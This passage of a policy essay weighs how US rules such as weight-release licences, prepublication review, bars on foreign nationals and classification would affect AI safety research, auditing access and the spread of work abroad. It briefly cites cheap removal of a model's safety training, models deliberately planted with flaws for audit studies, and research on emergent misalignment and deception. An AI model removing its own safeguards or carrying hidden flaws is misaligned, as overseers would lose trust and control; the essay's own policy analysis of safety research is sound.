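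Physical limits also make it safer to publish biology papers. Someone who reads how Fouchier altered H5N1 still needs the virus, a suitable laboratory and considerable skill. Governments can therefore control the materials and leave most of the literature open. A similar approach could work for AI papers that readers need thousands of chips to apply. But many interpretability methods run on one or two chips, and inspectors could hardly track such small numbers.

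The other large difference is who funds the work. Every US policy on enhanced pathogens since 2014 has relied on federal funding, which pays for much of the research. The 2026 policy acknowledges that the government would need further legal authority to stop privately funded work. In AI, private companies pay for the most capable models. A rule that worked through federal grants would restrict university groups that look for faults in those models, but not the companies that build them.

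## What each kind of rule would change, and how exemptions could limit the loss

A government that wanted to restrict more than federally funded AI research would have four main options: a licence for releasing weights, prepublication review of methods, a bar on foreign nationals, and classification of the research. The US government has applied only one of these to AI models, the bar on foreign nationals, for about three weeks in June 2026, so most claims about the effects are projections. The table assumes that the United States adopts one rule at a time and that other countries do not follow.

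| | Licence for releasing weights | Prepublication review | Bar on foreign nationals | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could still work | Almost everyone | Everyone | US citizens, permanent residents and foreigners with a licence | People with clearance |
| On which models | Old open models, foreign ones and licensed new ones | The same as now | Closed models for those allowed, open models for everyone | The newest, but only in secure buildings |
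| Typical wait | 62 days per release, at the 2025 average for export licences | The length of the review, for every paper | 62 days per licence, at the same average | 243 days for a new Top Secret clearance |
| What they could publish | Papers freely, but perhaps not altered weights | Whatever reviewers approve | Most results | Summaries at most |
| Who could check it | Anyone with the same weights | Anyone, but only after approval | For closed models, only those allowed to use them | Other people with clearance |

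### A licence for releasing weights

Researchers would notice little at first, because they would keep every model they had already downloaded and most of the strongest new open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, none of which would need an American licence.

American open models would arrive later. The average US export licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July. According to the same letter, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had lost about 20% of its staff. Some companies in a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026) had waited one to two years, although exports to China probably get more scrutiny than most. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only 84 days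 apart. An open developer that worked at that pace and waited 62 days for each licence would publish each model about three weeks before the next one was ready.

The rule could do more damage by restricting altered models than by restricting new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws in 56 copies of an open model and released them. If altered weights counted as new weights, they would have needed permission for each copy. Regulators could exempt changes that take little computing power, but this would also exempt people who strip out safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

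A better exemption would cover altered versions of any model that is already public. A stripped copy of such a model adds little danger, because anyone with $200 could make one. But the exemption would not help researchers who need a new model. A developer could also exploit it by publishing a huge improvement to an old model as an alteration, so regulators would need to limit how much training an exempt alteration could involve.

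Other designs would change when or how a developer releases weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model further as they show that it is safe. They found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe enough. Toh and Jain would sort models into three tiers and never allow downloads of the most capable. They would require special access for auditors and red-teamers to models in the upper two tiers, and want independent bodies, not developers, to define the tiers.

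A fixed delay would be simpler to run. Suppose developers had to wait six months before publishing weights, and gave selected testers access in the meantime. The best open model was about three months behind the closed ones in early December 2026, so researchers would be working with models about nine months behind. The delay would be useful if software companies used it to fix flaws the model could find. It would do less against biological weapons, because six months is rarely long enough to develop a vaccine or tighten the screening of DNA orders worldwide.

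No country has adopted any of these designs, and a US licence would meet resistance. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July, when the administration was considering limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not.

### Studying weights without having a copy

Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity without holding its weights if someone else hosts the model for them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already hosts open models for this purpose. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it.

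A researcher writes a short program on their own computer that specifies which of the model's layers to read and which numbers to overwrite. NDIF's servers run the model, make the changes and send back the results. Many people share one loaded copy of the model, so each pays nothing and needs no special hardware. This access is enough for probes and activation patching.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, explains that most academics cannot afford or manage the hardware for open models with more than about 100 billion parameters. NDIF lets them use Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of its generation. On its website, NDIF reports more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. The service clearly works and people use it, though NDIF doesn't say how many of those citations come from safety research.

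Bau also wants to host closed models this way. The main worry is theft, which NDIF could make very slow by limiting how much data users can download. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 2,000 gigabytes. If all users together could download only five gigabytes a day, a thief who took the entire allowance would need 400 days, and the host would probably notice. Most experiments need far smaller downloads, because researchers can do the heavy calculation on the server.

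All the models NDIF advertises are open, so nobody has yet shown that AI companies would accept this arrangement. A company that accepted it could still withdraw its model later, leaving researchers with no copy on which to repeat their experiments. The company might also worry that detailed access to the model's internal activity would reveal how it was built, even if the weights stayed secure.

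According to NDIF, anyone in the world can use its software on their own hardware, but only people with a US affiliation or collaborator can use its free computing. If the government again treated remote use of a closed model as an export, as it did in June, many foreign researchers could not use a hosted closed model even with a US collaborator.

Government laboratories could offer similar services. Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, ALCF, runs an inference service that gives scientists shared access to models on its own machines. The service works much like a commercial API, so an auditor would need extra tools to look inside a model, but Argonne already has the building, hardware and staff.

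### Prepublication review of methods

With prepublication review, researchers could run the same experiments but would have to wait to share the results. These delays would add up because each group builds on the previous group's work. If every review took 62 days, publishing a discovery, a correction and a reply to the correction would take about six months longer. Work on emergent misalignment went through more rounds of publication than that in less than two years.

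The number of papers makes this hard to avoid. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. If an official could assess one paper every working day, reviewing those papers would take 23 officials a full year. Rejected papers and work that appears elsewhere would add to the load. By contrast, the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers by 1982. Officials would have to select a small share of AI papers for review or have a machine do most of the reading.

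An exemption for safety research would reduce the load, but if it covered any work with a safety purpose, companies could describe almost anything as safety work. The history of RLHF suggests that some of these descriptions would be accurate. An exemption only for work that measures existing models would be easier to apply. Probes, dangerous-capability tests and attempts to replicate earlier results would qualify, so most corrections to published alignment research could go ahead without delay. Better reward models and training-data filters would not qualify, although developers probably need these as much as they need measurements.

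An exemption like the one the Wassenaar countries adopted in 2017 would protect a researcher who reports a jailbreak to the model's developer, but not researchers at two universities who want to share findings about why a model deceives its users.

Vagle recommends First Amendment protections for any licensing system, which suggests a short deadline, written reasons and an appeal to a court. The deadline would also need a penalty for missing it. US law already requires officials to decide on an export licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that BIS is holding some applications indefinitely. A bill before the US Congress in April 2026 responded to the delays partly by restating the 90-day limit.

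The obvious fix for delays is to let researchers publish if the agency misses its deadline. That would give the agency a reason to answer on time, but it might refuse any paper it had no time to read. An appeal would correct some of those refusals, but companies could afford one more easily than a doctoral student, and a student whose paper came out a year late might already have lost a job because of the delay.

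### A bar on foreign nationals

Restrictions on foreign nationals would exclude a large part of the American research workforce. Carnegie's researchers sampled more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and used the country of each person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. People with American first degrees made up 13% of authors, and 89% of them worked in the United States. Together, people working in the United States made up 34% of authors. So the share of US-based authors with an American first degree was roughly:

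(0.13 × 0.89) ÷ 0.34 ≈ 34%

The other 66% took their first degree abroad. An older CSET study, using 2022 data, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

None of these figures is based on citizenship or specific to safety researchers. Many people born or educated abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign, so the share that a bar would exclude is probably well below two-thirds. But excluding even one researcher in three would disrupt most teams. If teams formed at random, only about 20% of four-person teams would keep all their members (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The others would have to replace someone, split up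 the work or apply for a licence.

Excluded researchers could still use open models and publish what they found, but they could not check claims about closed ones. Schreiber and Goldstein in Jerusalem reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o before testing it on open models, and under this rule they would have had to skip the GPT-4o experiment.

Evaluators already have a few exemptions from the rule for biological tests. Besides the general exemption for Australia Group countries, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a licence exception called GOV, which lets exporters share controlled technology with a foreign government agency that works with the United States or an ally on biodefence, as long as the agency uses it for official purposes. This might cover some work by UK AISI, but would not cover a professor or a private testing company.

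Bloomfield and colleagues want a new exception that would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. The exception might cover only specialists from low-risk countries. Organisations would have to screen their staff, follow security procedures, keep records for the government and accept regular audits. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a guaranteed response time for any evaluator who still needs a licence, and exceptions for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because evaluators usually run these alongside the biological ones.

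The closest equivalent to such an exception for a whole AI model was the Commerce Department's June 2026 list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5. It restored access for more than 100 organisations and their foreign staff at once, which individual licences could hardly have done. But the list was for organisations that defend software, not for evaluators.

An exception for researchers from allied countries would also leave out the largest foreign group, those from China. In CSET's study, 50 of the leading researchers in the United States came from China, compared with 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom. Officials could vet people individually instead, but that would bring back much of the delay the exception was meant to remove.

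### Full classification

If Congress passed the law needed to classify privately funded alignment research, researchers would need a security clearance to work on the newest models. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so classification would also exclude most foreign nationals.

Getting a first clearance is slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives the latest averages for employees of defence contractors.

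| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Anthropic could release almost three new versions of Mythos in 243 days at its pace last summer. The official figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* are much lower, at 60 days for high-risk investigations and 40 for moderate-risk ones, but they cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that much of the data agencies reported between 2020 and 2024 understated how long people waited.

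The government could shorten the wait by starting with people who already have clearance. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Department of War takes at most about two days to accept someone whom another organisation has already vetted. About 80% of new workers start on a preliminary decision, though this estimate uses data from only half of agencies, and starting work this way does not mean that they can see classified information. Hundreds of thousands of private contractors' employees have clearances, but probably few of them know how to train a probe.

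Cleared auditors could publish a summary of what they found. METR's staff at Anthropic already work in a similar way, under company rather than government rules, and they have published findings that embarrassed the company. But readers could not check a classified audit. Some of the best auditors might also refuse a clearance, just as most of the experts invited to review Skipjack refused.

To protect secrets during an audit, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures used in other industries, such as escorts and rooms where auditors read documents on site. They also discuss technical methods that might let people take part remotely. A secure enclave runs an evaluator's test on a company's model inside protected hardware, so neither side sees the other's secrets, but at present everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a claim about a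 model without revealing the model, but they are still too inefficient for large-scale calculations.

A second team with the same access would be a better check than a longer summary. It could repeat the most important tests and publish whether it agreed. A fixed end date for secrecy would also help. Open models usually match the scores of closed ones within months, and after that, keeping the closed models' capabilities secret mostly withholds information from safety researchers. But the agency that classified the work would probably keep the power to extend the date, and might do so whenever a finding was awkward.

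### Many teams or a few with better access

Classification would replace many outside groups with a few cleared ones. The evaluator workforce is already small, with six METR people at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research working on OpenAI's models. By contrast, researchers from 466 institutions applied for the Alignment Project's first grants. Whether the cleared groups could make up for losing the others depends on how much better they are at finding problems.

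Suppose a model has one serious flaw and n independent teams look for it. If each team has a probability p of finding it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The numbers below are invented to show how this works, not estimates for real teams.

| Teams | Chance for each team | Overlap in methods | Chance that at least one team finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | None | 87% |
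| 5 | 5% | None | 23% |
| 5 | 34% | None | 87% |
| 40 | 5% | Eight groups of five, each with one shared method | 34% |
| 5 | 34% | All share one method | 34% |

Five teams would each need about a 34% chance of success to match forty teams with a 5% chance each, so better access would have to make each team nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

White-box access might help auditors find some flaws. On one of Sheshadri and colleagues' planted biases, sparse autoencoders raised an AI auditor's success rate from 6% to 50%. If five independent teams each had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would find it 97% of the time. But the best black-box tools did even better, both on this flaw and overall, so white-box access might add little for teams that already have good black-box tools.

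More information and time could raise p even if white-box tools don't, though Charnock and colleagues don't measure by how much. More information and time should also reduce false alarms, which the formula does not include. Forty teams with little information might raise so many false alarms that the developer overlooks the one real flaw.

The formula also assumes that teams succeed or fail independently. Real teams download the same tools, read the same papers and study the same few models. In the table's eight-group example, the five teams in each group share a method, so they all succeed or all fail. The forty teams are therefore no more likely to produce a success than eight independent teams, and five independent teams could match them with only about an 8% chance of success each.

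This weakens the case for simply having many people look, but it doesn't favour a small group of approved auditors. Those auditors may be more alike than outsiders, since one company or agency chooses them, trains them on the same systems and shows them the same documents. If a government could clear only five teams, it would do better to choose teams that disagree about methods than the five with the best reputations. Outsiders without clearance could add the most by trying approaches that none of the five would use, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper chip.

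### Where the work would go

If American models became harder to use, many researchers and companies would switch to Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat two releases as responses to the June directive. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as available without borders, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Qwen. Z.ai's advertising may have been a response, but GLM-5.2 itself must have been in development before the directive, because training a leading model takes much longer than a day.

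They also report that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so low prices and good performance probably explain more of it than export controls do. Switching to Chinese models would let safety researchers keep experimenting on open models, but it would not let them test the closed American models, which would still be available to paying customers.

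Chinese models may not remain available either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance these goals.

Researchers move less readily than projects do. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet Carnegie found that in 2025 the United States had 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every one of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022.

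Existing researchers would therefore probably stay, at least for a while, so the loss is more likely to come from people who never join. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69% between 2022 and 2025, which Carnegie attributes partly to better jobs there and partly to US visa restrictions. Some of those working in China might otherwise have joined American safety teams, but a survey of people who left those teams would not include them.

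Restrictions could also push AI companies to pay for deeper audits. A company that needs a licence to release a model has to convince officials that the model is safe, and an independent report is good evidence. A company that can no longer count on thousands of outsiders to find flaws for free may also want to replace them. Events in 2026 fit this idea. In June, Anthropic promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for joint research, and by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access.

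But the companies had other reasons. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that internal testing had failed, and calls for independent oversight grew in September. Nobody can tell how much the June directive contributed. A company that buys an audit to satisfy a regulator has little reason to buy more than the regulator demands, or to invite an auditor who might recommend against release.

Money may not be the main shortage. METR has plenty from donors but still depends on companies for access, so a rule requiring companies to grant access would help it more than one encouraging them to pay.
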